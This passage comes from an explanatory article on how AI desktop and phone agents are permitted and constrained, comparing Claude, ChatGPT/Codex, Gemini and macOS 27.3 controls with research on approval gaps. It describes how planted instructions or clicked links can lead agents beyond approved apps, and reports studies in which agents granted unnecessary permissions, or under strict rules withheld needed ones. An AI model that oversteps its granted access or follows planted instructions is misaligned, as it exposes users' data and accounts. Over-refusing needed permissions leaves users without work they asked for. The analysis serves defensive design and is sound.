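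Anthropic has also changed how Claude works on the screen. In May, the command-line version hid the user's other apps while Claude worked and restored them afterwards. On recent Macs, Claude now works in background windows and leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user. It generally waits while the user is typing, and asks once per session before a task takes over the full screen.

This probably makes misdirected clicks less likely. In the Android attacks by Qian and colleagues, each tap went to whatever was at that point on the screen. A click that doesn't use the pointer presumably goes to a particular window, so a new window on top shouldn't intercept it. But the user and Claude now share the clipboard and files while both are working, so accidents like the salary in Lena's letter become more likely. The user also has less reason to watch Claude.

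Anthropic tries to keep Claude away from its own approval prompts. In the command-line version, the prompts appear in the terminal window, which Anthropic leaves out of Claude's screenshots. The user can stop Claude by pressing Escape, and Anthropic's software intercepts the key so that planted instructions can't use it to dismiss a dialog. Stopping Claude doesn't undo what it has already done, such as a page request that Chrome has sent to a website.

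Anthropic's advice is much stricter than its checks. The company strongly advises against using the feature for financial, legal or medical matters, or in apps that contain other people's personal information. Nearly every inbox contains such information, so a user who followed this advice closely could hardly let Claude use an email app on the screen.

### Why a view-only browser can still load a page

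If a browser is view-only, Claude can't click or type in its window, but the browser still opens addresses that the operating system sends it. When Claude clicks a link in an email, the operating system sends the address to the browser, and the page loads.

If the user has approved Chrome, Claude can then read the page. In principle, Claude could write an address in a notes app, click it, read the result in Chrome and repeat this with other addresses. This would be slow, but it could reach any site where the user is signed in. It would also avoid the website permissions that apply when Claude uses the browser through Anthropic's Chrome extension.

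The restriction still prevents a lot of damage. Claude can't type a password into the page or press a Submit button, so it couldn't have submitted Lena's conference form. But it could have opened the link that approved the expense claim, because that link needed no further click.

### A confirmation dialog for some links

Claude can display small apps inside a conversation, such as a project board from a connected service. When one of these embedded apps asks to open a web page, Claude normally shows the user the address and waits for confirmation. Anthropic added this dialog so that an embedded app can't silently send the user to another site. If the user dismisses the dialog in the web or desktop version, the page doesn't open and the app receives an error.

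Email apps lack a check like this. If Lena's email app had shown her the address of the conference form before opening it, she could have noticed her diagnosis at the end of it. The dialog would have helped less with the expense claim, because the approval link was just a long code. She might still have wondered why the agent wanted to open the expenses site when she had asked only for a summary.

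Some links skip the dialog. Developers whose connectors appear in Anthropic's public directory can declare trusted destinations, which open immediately. Anthropic limits this exception in several ways:

- Connectors that users add themselves can't declare trusted destinations.
- A destination must be a secure web address, such as `https://example.com`, or a custom scheme that belongs to the developer's own app. Developers can't list general schemes such as `mailto:`, `tel:` or `file:`.
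- Listing `https://example.com` doesn't cover `https://blog.example.com` or a lookalike address.
- The request must follow a real action by the user in the embedded app, such as clicking a button. A link that the app opens on a timer still brings up the dialog.
- In Claude's desktop app, links with custom schemes don't get the exception.

The exception covers every page at a listed address, whatever data is added to the end of the address. If the conference organisers had listed their site, a button in their embedded app could open the form with Lena's diagnosis in the address, without showing her a dialog. This matters less when the embedded app already has the data and belongs to the same organisation as the site, but more when opening the page changes something, because a button labelled "View" could open a link that approves something.

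When a link skips the dialog, the embedded app receives a success message as soon as Claude has tried to open the page. Anthropic warns developers that the message doesn't confirm the page opened.

### How ChatGPT and Gemini compare

OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins for the ChatGPT desktop app. One operates desktop apps, another uses a browser built into ChatGPT, and the third uses the user's regular Chrome, including sites where they are already signed in. OpenAI now keeps separate lists of allowed apps, websites allowed in Chrome and websites allowed in the built-in browser, and users can review them.

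A website list is more precise than permission for a whole browser, because Lena could allow her dentist's site without allowing the expenses system. But the list presumably governs only what ChatGPT does through the browser plugins, so a link it clicks in her email app could still open the expenses system. The page would open in the browser where she is signed in to her accounts, even if she had asked ChatGPT to do its web research in the built-in one.

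OpenAI sets two firmer limits for Codex. Codex can't operate terminal apps or its own app through the screen, because doing so could bypass OpenAI's security policies. It also can't enter an administrator's credentials or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. An agent that could answer those prompts could give itself permissions the user never considered.

Users can choose "Always allow" for an app, and Codex won't ask about it again. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that Codex can also keep working while the Mac is locked. The screen shows that Codex is using the Mac, and anyone who wants to take over has to unlock it. Running while locked is convenient for long tasks, but if a link opens the wrong app at night, nobody is likely to notice until morning.

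Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as a way to automate repetitive work across apps and websites. According to *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (AiSeek, 2026), users choose which apps Gemini may access, approve actions, and pause or stop it when they want. Gemini works in the background, and a live preview shows what it is doing. The first release is for US subscribers who use it in English.

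The preview could reveal some cross-app effects that a hidden window would conceal, but only if it shows the other app and the user is watching. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports from Google's documentation that Gemini asks for confirmation before sensitive operations and that "Always allow" carries over to later tasks. Google also warns that Gemini can read login codes displayed in other apps, and that instructions planted in one app could cause Gemini to act in another app it is allowed to use.

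Gemini also backs up files during a task. The backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. They could help if Gemini deleted the wrong drafts from Lena's project folder and she noticed before they expired, but they couldn't retrieve an email or cancel a payment.

| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex | Gemini for Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long an app approval lasts | One session in the command-line version | Until the user removes it, with "Always allow" | Across tasks, with "Always allow" |
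| Terminals and code editors | Click-only in May 2026 | Codex can't operate terminals | Google warns of higher risk |
| What the user sees | The agent works in the background by default on recent Macs | Codex can work while the Mac is locked | A live preview |
| Confirmation of risky actions | Claude asks before using new apps, and a scan looks for planted instructions | Codex may ask | Gemini asks |

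### Apple's new permission for controlling other apps

macOS 27.2 has a single permission for programs that control other apps, called "Device Control and Data Access". Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a 9to5Mac report that programs with this permission can read and send email, edit contacts, record the screen and control any app. The user can't give an agent control of Mail alone, so only the agent's own software limits it to approved apps.

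Apple decided that this was too broad for agents. It first announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access, a related permission that lets a program read nearly all the user's files. Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that could expose emails, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk, and expected more capable and autonomous agents to make the problem worse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

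On 16 November 2026, Apple released a second test version of macOS 27.3 that splits "Device Control and Data Access" in two. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology such as screen readers. "System & App Protection Override" is for other programs that control apps, including agents. The user can choose which apps an agent may control, for example allowing Mail but not Messages, and can require a program to request permission each time it needs access. An indicator appears in the menu bar when one app is controlling another.

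Apple hadn't released the change to the public by early December. MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) reports that developers received a release candidate on 7 December, which will become the public version if Apple finds no more bugs. The new choices apply only to new permission requests, so an agent that already has the broad permission will keep it after the update. The people who adopted agents earliest may therefore get the least protection unless they change their settings.

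For new approvals, the user's choice of apps should provide a useful second barrier. If Anthropic's software mistakenly let Claude click in Messages, macOS could refuse the click because the user had chosen only Mail. But the choice of apps probably wouldn't stop a link in Mail from opening Chrome, because Claude would be controlling only Mail. The indicator would presumably show that Claude was controlling Mail, but not what happened in Chrome.

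#### Objections to the new settings

In *System & App Protection Override*, Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026) finds the settings hard to understand. Tsai notes that Apple promised a single method in which users would select a program from a list. The test version had no list, so users had to press a plus button and find the program themselves. They then chose particular apps or overrode the protections for the whole Mac.

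Apple also uses the word "control" for three settings. The new setting lets a program control apps, and Apple still describes the Accessibility setting as letting programs control apps as if they were the user. The third is a separate Automation setting. Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* gives the example of a program that uses Reminders on the user's behalf. Someone who limits an agent to Mail in one setting may not realise that another setting lets the agent, or the terminal it uses, send commands to Calendar.

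Tsai also compares Apple's two broadest permissions, overriding the protections and Full Disk Access. The first doesn't seem to grant the second, but a program with only the first could get some of the same data by controlling other apps. For example, an agent that can't read the mail files on the disk can still open Mail and read the messages there.

If the user overrides the protections for the whole Mac, a large dialog lists the consequences, each with a red button to confirm. One consequence is "Browse As You on Websites". This is a better warning than Anthropic's for Finder or the terminal, because the user learns that the agent can use their signed-in accounts. Someone who chooses only Mail presumably doesn't see this warning, even though a click in Mail can open a web page where they are signed in.

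In a second post, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, Tsai (2026) explains that a program can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen, so it has to give the user instructions for changing the settings. Tsai would like an option to let a program read files without changing them. This would prevent accidental deletions, but an agent could still send the files' contents somewhere else.

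Peter Steinberger, a developer known for the agent OpenClaw, complained that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had responded with "some new scary alerts". He couldn't leave an agent to build iPhone apps unattended, even on a Mac with no data to protect.

Steinberger is right that the same alert makes less sense on an empty test machine than on Lena's work laptop, and Apple's settings don't distinguish between the two machines. Still, much of the extra effort comes when the user sets up the agent. Once the user has chosen the apps, macOS shouldn't need to ask about them again unless the user has opted to be asked every time. An agent that keeps needing new apps would have more trouble working alone.

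In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees agrees that agents are a real risk but disputes Apple's claim that Full Disk Access exists for backup programs. On Voorhees's own Mac, launchers, a news reader and a football game from Apple's subscription service all had this access. Restrictions designed for agents can therefore affect many programs unrelated to AI.

The menu bar indicator has drawn complaints too. Gruber (2026), in *MacOS 27.3’s Live Activity Indicator for ‘System & App Protection Override’*, supports the more prominent permission dialogs because the old ones made exceptional powers look ordinary. But Gruber runs several utilities that use these powers constantly, so the indicator is always visible. On a test machine, it appeared in the middle of the menu bar and showed a count of ten apps. If an agent were added, the user would have to notice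 the count change from ten to eleven.

Clicking the indicator opens a list of the programs, showing which powers each one used and when. Programs stay on the list for a while after they stop, perhaps an hour, so a user who was away may still see that an agent was active. In the release candidate, an administrator can turn the indicator off for individual programs. If it is off for every active program, a plainer menu item remains that users can't remove.

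### Which paths the controls cover

The table compares the controls with five paths from earlier sections. "Partly" means that a control helps only under the condition given.

| Control | A link opens an unapproved app | A click lands in the wrong app | A shared file changes | A calendar change notifies guests | Data moves between two approved apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each app | No | Partly, if the software checks the app at the moment of the click | No | No | No |
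| Blocked apps | No | Partly, on the same condition | No | No | No |
| Hidden windows | No, but the agent can't see the result | Partly, if clicks can't reach them | No | No | No |
| View-only browsers | No | Yes, if the wrong app is a browser | No | No | Partly, by preventing typing in the browser |
| Claude's link dialog | Partly, for links in embedded apps | No | No | No | Partly, if the data is visible in the address |
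| Confirmation of risky actions | Partly, if the product recognises the risk | Partly, if it checks the new screen | Partly, if it recognises the risk | Partly, if it mentions the guests | Partly, if it shows the data and the destination |
| Choice of apps in macOS 27.3 | No | Yes, if the user hasn't chosen that app | No | No | No |
| Indicator in macOS 27.3 | No | No, but it may leave a record | No | No | No |

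Most of the controls are best at keeping clicks inside approved apps. Claude's link dialog appears when an embedded app tries to open something else, but it covers only a small share of the links an agent might click. Only confirmation of risky actions could help with all five paths, and it depends on the product recognising what an action will do and someone then answering sensibly.

### When the agent answers the prompt

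Phone agents sometimes answer permission prompts themselves. An app may ask for access to the microphone or contacts while the agent is working in it, and the agent can press Allow like any other button. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests whether agents grant only the permissions their tasks need.

The researchers used 67 tasks in five Android apps: Calendar, Contacts, Clock, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic. At the third step of each task, they showed the agent a made-up permission prompt in the style of Android's own. They ran every task on each of four models at four levels of request, for a total of 1,072 trials.

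The clock app illustrates the levels. An agent setting an alarm should let the app send notifications, because otherwise the alarm might not alert the user. The app also requested access to the user's location to update time zones, contacts to share alarms with friends, and the microphone to turn off alarms by voice. These features might be useful, but the task doesn't need them, so the agent should refuse these requests or ask the user.

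Three outside experts on agent safety reviewed the requests without seeing the models' answers. A majority agreed that the agent should refuse or ask about every request the researchers had labelled unnecessary. They disagreed about one supposedly legitimate request, in which the Contacts app asked for phone access while the agent was only looking someone up.

The table shows how often each model pressed Allow. The first figure in each cell is for necessary requests and the second for unnecessary ones, so the ideal result is 100% / 0%.

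| Model | No extra instructions | Short reminder | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69% | 94% / 23% | 32% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% / 56% | 93% / 18% | 53% / 2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% / 27% | 68% / 16% | 28% / 1% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 26% | 35% / 3% | 16% / 0% |

Without extra instructions, Gemini granted more than two thirds of the unnecessary requests. GPT-5 granted far fewer but did not grant about a third of the necessary ones. A short reminder to ask whether the task required the permission helped Gemini and Qwen considerably. A four-step check had the models identify the task and the permission, decide whether the permission was strictly necessary, and press Deny if it was not. It nearly eliminated unnecessary permissions but led every model to withhold many that the task needed.

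Another experiment changed only the name of the app making the request. During a calendar task, the models granted a permission to Calendar in 26 of 32 trials, but never granted it when the identical prompt named PiMusic. Withholding it from PiMusic seems reasonable, since a music player has no obvious part in a calendar task.

But the models also sometimes approved a request that made little sense. In another prompt, Calendar asked for access to the user's contacts so that the user could share playlists. Across the four models, the agents allowed this identically worded request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They appear to have given too much weight to whether the app belonged in the task and too little to what it was asking for.

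The effects of these mistakes can outlast the task. The agent gives the permission to the app, not to itself, and the app keeps it until someone revokes it. For example, if an agent let Zoom use the camera for one meeting, an attack like the one on Gemini could later exploit that permission.

The study used artificial prompts, one agent framework and five apps. Stronger models have since appeared, so newer agents may do better. However, the researchers included no attacker and gave the agents readable text as well as screenshots, so the errors didn't come from attacks or from failing to read the screen. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, a separate permission system that automatically approves well-tested, low-risk requests and leaves the rest to the user.

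OpenAI's rule for Codex avoids the problem on the Mac by preventing the agent from approving any privacy prompts. But an unattended task may then have to wait for its user, which is close to Steinberger's complaint.

### Predicting the user's answer

Leaving every decision to the user isn't reliable either. Wu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that agents don't fit the usual permission models. Granting permissions at installation requires people to know in advance what a program will need, but an agent works that out during the task. Asking each time would interrupt people constantly, because an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request.

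The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a future personal assistant to share their data in scenarios such as health, finance and entertainment. Participants often allowed more or less than the task required. The context, the data and their general concern about privacy affected their decisions. But each person's choices tended to be consistent within a context, and different people often made similar choices.

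That consistency makes the decisions partly predictable. Wu and colleagues built a permission assistant that uses a language model to analyse the user's earlier decisions. It also draws on the choices of people with similar preferences, much as film recommendation systems do. The assistant runs outside the agent's model, which cannot access it directly, so a planted instruction that misled the agent would not automatically change the permission decision.

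The assistant predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the user, and a history of one to four requests raised this by 10.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the assistant answered only with high confidence, but this left more decisions for the user.

An accuracy of 85.1% means roughly one mistake in every seven decisions. If Lena's agent made 50 decisions about her data in a day, the assistant would get about seven wrong. Some mistakes would only be inconvenient, such as withholding her name from a booking form, but others could reveal a diagnosis. The confident version gets about one in 18 of the decisions it makes wrong, so it would suit data such as a seat preference better than medical records.

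The assistant also covers only access to data. It might learn that Lena shares her dietary needs with restaurants but not with conference organisers, which would have helped with the registration form. But it wouldn't identify a link in her email as one that approves an expense claim. Its training data came from choices in imagined situations, where nobody faced the consequences of sharing too much or had an agent stop halfway through a booking.

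## Approvals that cover what happens next

Permission prompts usually describe an action, such as using an email app or running a command. Users care mostly about what the action does, so a prompt could also state the action's effects, including those in other apps. To do this, the software would have to predict them.

### A graph of Lena's apps

To see what an email permission can lead to, draw each of Lena's apps as a point, and draw an arrow from one app to another if the first can trigger something in the second. Suppose she uses Gmail and has seven apps, with these arrows between them:

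- Mail → Browser: a link in an email opens a web page.
- Mail → Calendar: Gmail turns booking confirmations into events.
- Mail → Drive: emailing a file from Google Drive can change who may open it.
- Browser → Calendar: a link can accept an invitation, because Lena is signed in.
- Browser → Expenses: a link can approve a claim, for the same reason.
- Browser → Zoom: a meeting page opens the meeting app.
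- Calendar → Rooms: moving a meeting changes its booking in the office's room system.

Computing the reach of a grant means starting with the apps in it, adding every app that an arrow from them leads to, and repeating until no new apps appear. If the grant contains only Mail, the first round adds Browser, Calendar and Drive, the second adds Expenses, Zoom and Rooms, and the third adds nothing. Permission for one app therefore reaches all seven. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, calls such a set a "blast radius". The set would be larger if it included other people's apps, since the agent can email those people.

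Removing arrows can shrink the reach, but each arrow does something useful. Each case in the table is the full graph with one arrow removed.

| Arrow removed | Apps that leave the reach | What Lena loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail → Browser | Browser, Expenses, Zoom | Links in emails no longer open |
| Mail → Calendar | None | She has to enter flights and hotel stays herself |
| Mail → Drive | Drive | She has to share a file separately before emailing it |
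| Browser → Calendar | None | She has to sign in before answering an invitation from a link |
| Browser → Expenses | Expenses | She has to sign in for each claim |
| Browser → Zoom | Zoom | She has to open Zoom and type in the meeting number |
| Calendar → Rooms | Rooms | She has to rebook rooms by hand |

Removing the arrow from Mail to Browser cuts off three apps, but it's probably the arrow Lena would miss most. Removing one of the two arrows into Calendar doesn't cut off any apps, because the other still leads there. Removing both cuts off Calendar and Rooms.

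Lena can remove some arrows in her settings. Google's *Manage your events from Gmail* explains how to stop Gmail from adding bookings to the calendar. The feature is off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on elsewhere, so the same permission can do more in the US than in Germany. By default only Lena can see these events, even if she shares her calendar, so colleagues would learn about the hotel stay in the earlier example only if she had changed the events' visibility setting.

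Administrators can limit how much access people may give when Gmail, Google Chat or Google Calendar offers to share a Drive file, according to Google's *Restrict the access users can give to files*.

These settings apply to Lena as well as to her agent. To remove an arrow only for the agent, the software would need to distinguish the agent's clicks from Lena's, which apps mostly can't do.

The calculation can also exaggerate the reach. Rooms is on the list because Mail leads to Calendar and Calendar leads to Rooms. But the first arrow comes from events such as flights, which have no meeting room, so an action in Mail may never reach Rooms this way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) has the same problem with paths between agents, where successive arrows may come from different events, so it treats a path only as a warning that influence is possible. The absence of a path is more informative,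 provided no arrow is missing.

Drawing the arrows by hand for every user would be impractical. *X-AgentRed* (2026) uses an AI model to draw them for the tools of connected services. The model lists each tool's effects and what the tool needs before it can run, then draws an arrow where one tool's effect meets another's need. The paper uses the graph to find harmful sequences to test. The same sequence can also serve an ordinary request, so the graph alone isn't enough to decide which actions to forbid.

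An approval could instead keep the arrow and tell the user about it. Gmail already does this for Drive. If Lena emails a Drive file that the recipient can't open, Google prompts her to change the file's sharing settings before the message goes out. If she chooses "Anyone with the link", people who later receive the forwarded message can open the file too. An agent working on the screen could answer this prompt itself, so the product would still have to show Lena the effect.

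### What one approved command started

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied approvals that correctly identify a command but leave out some of what the command starts. They looked at coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. The agent typically shows a command, the developer approves it, and the product may keep a record of the approval for later checks.

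One of their cases involves Vite, a tool for building websites. Claude Code asked to install the software packages that Vite depends on, and got approval for that exact command. After installing them, the package manager automatically ran another script specified by the project, and the installation wrote files to the project folder. The researchers classified the approval as covering only the start of a program, because the prompt showed just the command.

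In another case, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, two other coding agents, each called a documentation tool through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The approval included the tool's name, but the call also contacted a server on the internet, and that contact was missing from the record.

| | Installing Vite's packages | Calling the documentation tool |
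|---|---|---|
| Approved action | One install command | One named tool |
| What it started | The package manager and a script chosen by the project | A request to a remote server |
| Effects recorded | Running a program | Using an MCP tool |
| Effects observed | Running a program, changing files | Using an MCP tool, using the network |
| Where the missing effect was visible beforehand | In the general meaning of "install" | In a small configuration file |

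The Vite gap is the less worrying of the two, since a developer who approves an installation presumably expects new files. But nobody could tell from the tool's name alone that it would use the network. A 123-byte file contained that information before the call, but the approval didn't use it.

### When two actions look the same

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if two actions need different decisions but any given approval rule has the same information about both, the rule can't guarantee the right decision for each.

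Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be all the information the rule can use about the two actions, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the correct decisions. The rule *F* may be random, so it turns its information into probabilities for each decision. The result is:

If *I*₁ = *I*₂ and *q*₁ ≠ *q*₂, then *F* can't choose *q*₁ for the first action and *q*₂ for the second with certainty.

Because the information is the same for both actions, *F* gives the same probabilities for both. To always be right, it would have to give both *q*₁ and *q*₂ a probability of 1. That is impossible because they are different decisions, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

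Suppose Lena's agent is about to click one of two links in an email. The rule should allow the first, which displays an expense claim, and refuse the second, which approves it. For either link, the rule receives only the description "open a link to the expenses system". If it allows such clicks with probability *p*, it is right about the first link with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*. Always allowing them gets the second link wrong every time, and flipping a coin gets each one wrong half the time.

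Giving the rule the full addresses would make the two actions different, so the theorem would no longer apply. This might not help much in practice, because approval links often contain only a code. Even a single address can have both effects at different times. If the site removes its confirmation page overnight, the same link that opened that page for Lena on Monday will approve the claim on Tuesday.

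The theorem rules out some tempting solutions. Having a more intelligent model or a more attentive user decide on approvals won't help unless they have more information. When nobody can get that information, Zhang and colleagues say the system has to refuse, ask again later, contain the effects, or assume that either effect may occur.

Stricter checks that the agent runs exactly what the user approved don't solve this problem either. In *Approval Laundering*, a separate paper with a similar name, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code on an approved command that saves changes to a project's history. Wang set up the project so that a script automatically added every changed file before each save, as some real projects do. In nine of 20 runs, the exact command that was approved saved a scratch file that the approval wasn't meant to cover, with no attacker involved.

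Wang then built a signed approval that specified the user, agent, session, tool, exact arguments, scope and expiry time. This stopped other agents and sessions from reusing an approval. But it would have changed the outcome in only one of the 20 runs with the scratch file, because the extra file appeared after these details had passed the check.

### How often the records missed something

Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with evidence of what happened afterwards. They sorted the effects into six classes: running programs, changing files, changing settings that persist in the session, using the network, using containers (packaged environments for running software) and using MCP tools. They counted a record as incomplete if it omitted any class of effect that occurred.

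In 40 of the 111 records, the approval's explicit wording left out an effect. Considering what the command generally does, such as changing files when it installs packages, reduced this to 17. Reading the project's own scripts and configuration files reduced it to 13.

| Source of the records | Records | Incomplete as stated | With the command's meaning | With project files too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
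| Constructed test cases | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| The same small tasks run in several agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The overall rate of 36% depends heavily on this mix, so it isn't a reliable estimate for everyday use. In the real projects, nearly every record left out at least one effect, but the missing effects were easy to find. All 13 persistent gaps came from constructed tests.

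An incomplete record also doesn't prove that the agent did something without permission. The researchers had evidence for only eight of the 40 gaps that someone had approved the exact command. They couldn't fully establish for any of them that the files present at approval were the ones the command then used.

### Predicting effects before approval

The figures for project files above come from an analysis done after the commands had run. To test whether a program could warn the user in time, Zhang and colleagues had it read the files and make a prediction before each command ran. They chose 18 projects the program hadn't seen, two for each of nine ways a command can start something else. In each pair, one project was expected to show extra effects and the other was a low-risk control. One project failed during setup, leaving 17.

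On average, the program predicted 92.6% of the effect classes that occurred in a workflow, up from 77.0% when it used only the command's general meaning. Its precision was 0.941 in both cases, so few predicted effects failed to occur. The number of missed effects fell from 10 to 3, all of them file changes. The program predicted the complete set of effects correctly for 13 workflows, up from 9.

These are good results for a program that only reads files and takes a fraction of a second. But an earlier version had a recall of 0.694 on another set of real projects, and the researchers improved the program by studying its errors there. Recall could fall again on projects that work in unfamiliar ways.

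Someone trying to hide an effect could also write the script to confuse the program. In a small experiment, the researchers tested the same command with two different scripts behind it. One wrote a file, and the other also contacted a network address, which the policy didn't allow. The program correctly allowed the first and blocked the second. When the researchers rewrote the second script in five ways, the program blocked three versions and wrongly allowed two.

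#### The price in extra prompts

Predicting an extra effect is useful only if the system acts on the prediction. In the main test, the system requested a further approval whenever it found signs that a command would start something else, which happened in 17 of the 18 cases. Seven of those requests were for workflows whose original record had missed an effect, nine were for workflows whose record had missed nothing, and one was for the project that failed during setup.

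The researchers later replayed the same predictions under stricter rules for when to ask:

| When the system asks again | Requests, out of 18 | Incomplete records caught, out of 7 | Requests when the record was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign that the command starts something else | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| A predicted extra effect or a warning | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, or any predicted network use | 9 | 5 | 4 |

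The second rule cut the requests by more than half but missed two of the seven incomplete records. Also asking about all network use added two requests and still missed both records. The second rule seems better for everyday work, because users who see a prompt for nearly every command are likely to stop reading the prompts. But the researchers tried these rules after seeing the results, on only 18 cases, so a different rule might work better on other projects.

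### Making the effect understandable

A further prompt also has to help the user decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

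The researchers' alternative shows the user's original instruction and a warning that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. A separate program tracks which files came from which data, so the warning doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Those who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the exact action, the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group got the same information, but with the consequence stated in a sentence, and approved 24.2%.

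Most of the improvement therefore came from providing the information at all. The further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people and the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points had a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People who were told the consequence decided slightly faster than those shown the log, in a median of 33 seconds instead of 39, but the median with an ordinary prompt was 16. They also approved fewer harmless requests than people given the ordinary prompt, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

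Participants who saw the prompt still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even though they knew they were in a study and half of the requests they saw were harmful. Someone who meets a harmful request once a month would probably be less alert.

### From commands to desktop apps

The theorem also applies to desktop apps, because it doesn't depend on what the actions are. The success rates for prediction are harder to apply there. A coding agent's commands mostly get their further instructions from files on the same computer, where a program can read them first, whereas the effect of a click in Lena's email app depends partly on settings on her computer and partly on other people's servers.

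The approval software could look up many of the local settings. Before the agent clicks a link, the software could find out which browser is the default and tell Lena that the link will open there. It could check again just before the click, in case the default has changed. To find out whether she is signed in to the site, it would have to inspect the browser's cookies or query the browser, which would give it access to an app Lena may have wanted to keep private.

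| What the agent wants to do in Mail | What the software could tell Lena | What might remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open the dentist's opening hours | Chrome will request a page from the dentist's site | What the site records about the visit |
| Open a link to an expense claim | Chrome will open the expenses system, where she is signed in | Whether the link approves the claim |
| Email a Drive file to a client | The client will be able to open the file | Whom the client will forward it to |
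| Ask a hotel for a room | Gmail adds confirmed bookings to her calendar | Whether the hotel will confirm |

The second row is the hardest because the information about what the link does is on the expenses company's server. Opening the link to find out could approve the claim. The site could publish what its links do, but the software would have to trust that description.

The screen often doesn't reveal enough either. *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps where the screen and the next action were identical, but the outcomes differed because of something hidden, such as the clipboard's contents or whether a file had already moved. Models that predicted the outcome from the screen and the action alone didn't get both outcomes right in any pair. As in the theorem, this was inevitable because a model that gives one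 answer to identical inputs can't match two different outcomes.

Giving the models the full history of earlier steps raised their scores only to between 5% and 16%. Adding a second model, trained to work out the hidden state from that history, raised them to between 60% and 77%. This approach would suit the clipboard problem, since the software may have seen what the agent copied. It wouldn't identify Lena's approval link, because nothing in the agent's history shows what the expenses server will do.

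Desktop computers have the same kind of hidden state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) points out that a saved and an unsaved document may differ by one character in the title bar. In its tests, the best model put three screenshots from one Linux session in the right order 65.1% of the time. If a model has trouble working out what has already happened, its predictions of what will happen next deserve some caution.

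Researchers have begun to build predictors for computer use. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. This could help an agent avoid mistakes in a document, but the model predicts only what happens in the app on the screen, not in other apps.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict an action's immediate and later consequences, then compares them with written safety rules. If it predicts a violation, the agent has to propose a different action. In one example, an agent is about to upgrade a computer's main copy of the programming language Python to get a project working, which would break other software that depends on the old version. The researchers report that agents behaved safely in over 97.6% of cases on two sets of tests, which included planted instructions and the agents'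 own misbehaviour.

In Lena's case, if the link says "Approve", a system like this could recognise that approving a claim is risky. But its inputs are the current screen, the task, the plan, the recent steps and the rules, so it could factor in her default browser or signed-in accounts only if they appeared in one of those.

The labels for effects would have to change too. A warning that a script uses the network is useful if the script is supposed to work offline. In an email app, nearly every useful action uses the network, so Lena would learn almost nothing from the same warning. She would need to know whether an action contacts another person, uses an account she is signed in to, gives someone access to a file or spends money.

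The software could ask only about the effects Lena considers important. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* similarly set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day began. Lena might always let the agent open pages where she isn't signed in, but want it to ask before contacting a client.

The software also needs a way to handle effects it can't predict. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program returns one of three results: allowed, violation, or unknown. Blocking everything unknown made the agent safer, but when part of the evidence was missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Desktop apps would often leave evidence missing, so passing unknown cases to the user, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, seems more practical. A prompt for the expense link could show that Lena is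 signed in to the site and that the link's effect there is unknown.

Unknown effects matter less if someone can undo them. *Cordon* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' actions, can reverse local changes such as edits to a file. It holds messages and other external effects until it has checked them, because they may be impossible to take back. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, want outside services to let software prepare a change, check it and cancel it if necessary. The expenses system could then record the agent's click as a provisional approval and pay nothing until Lena confirmed it. She would see the actual effect before deciding, so nobody would have to predict it from the link. However, the expenses company would have to build this feature.

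## Permissions for particular data and actions

Permission to use Calendar covers every event Lena has and everything the app can do with them. Several research systems replace it with narrower permissions, such as permission to read Thursday's events. An agent with only that permission couldn't move the budget review, so it couldn't set off the emails that follow. An agent with permission to move the review is a harder case, because the permission would also have to cover the effects on the guests and in the other apps.

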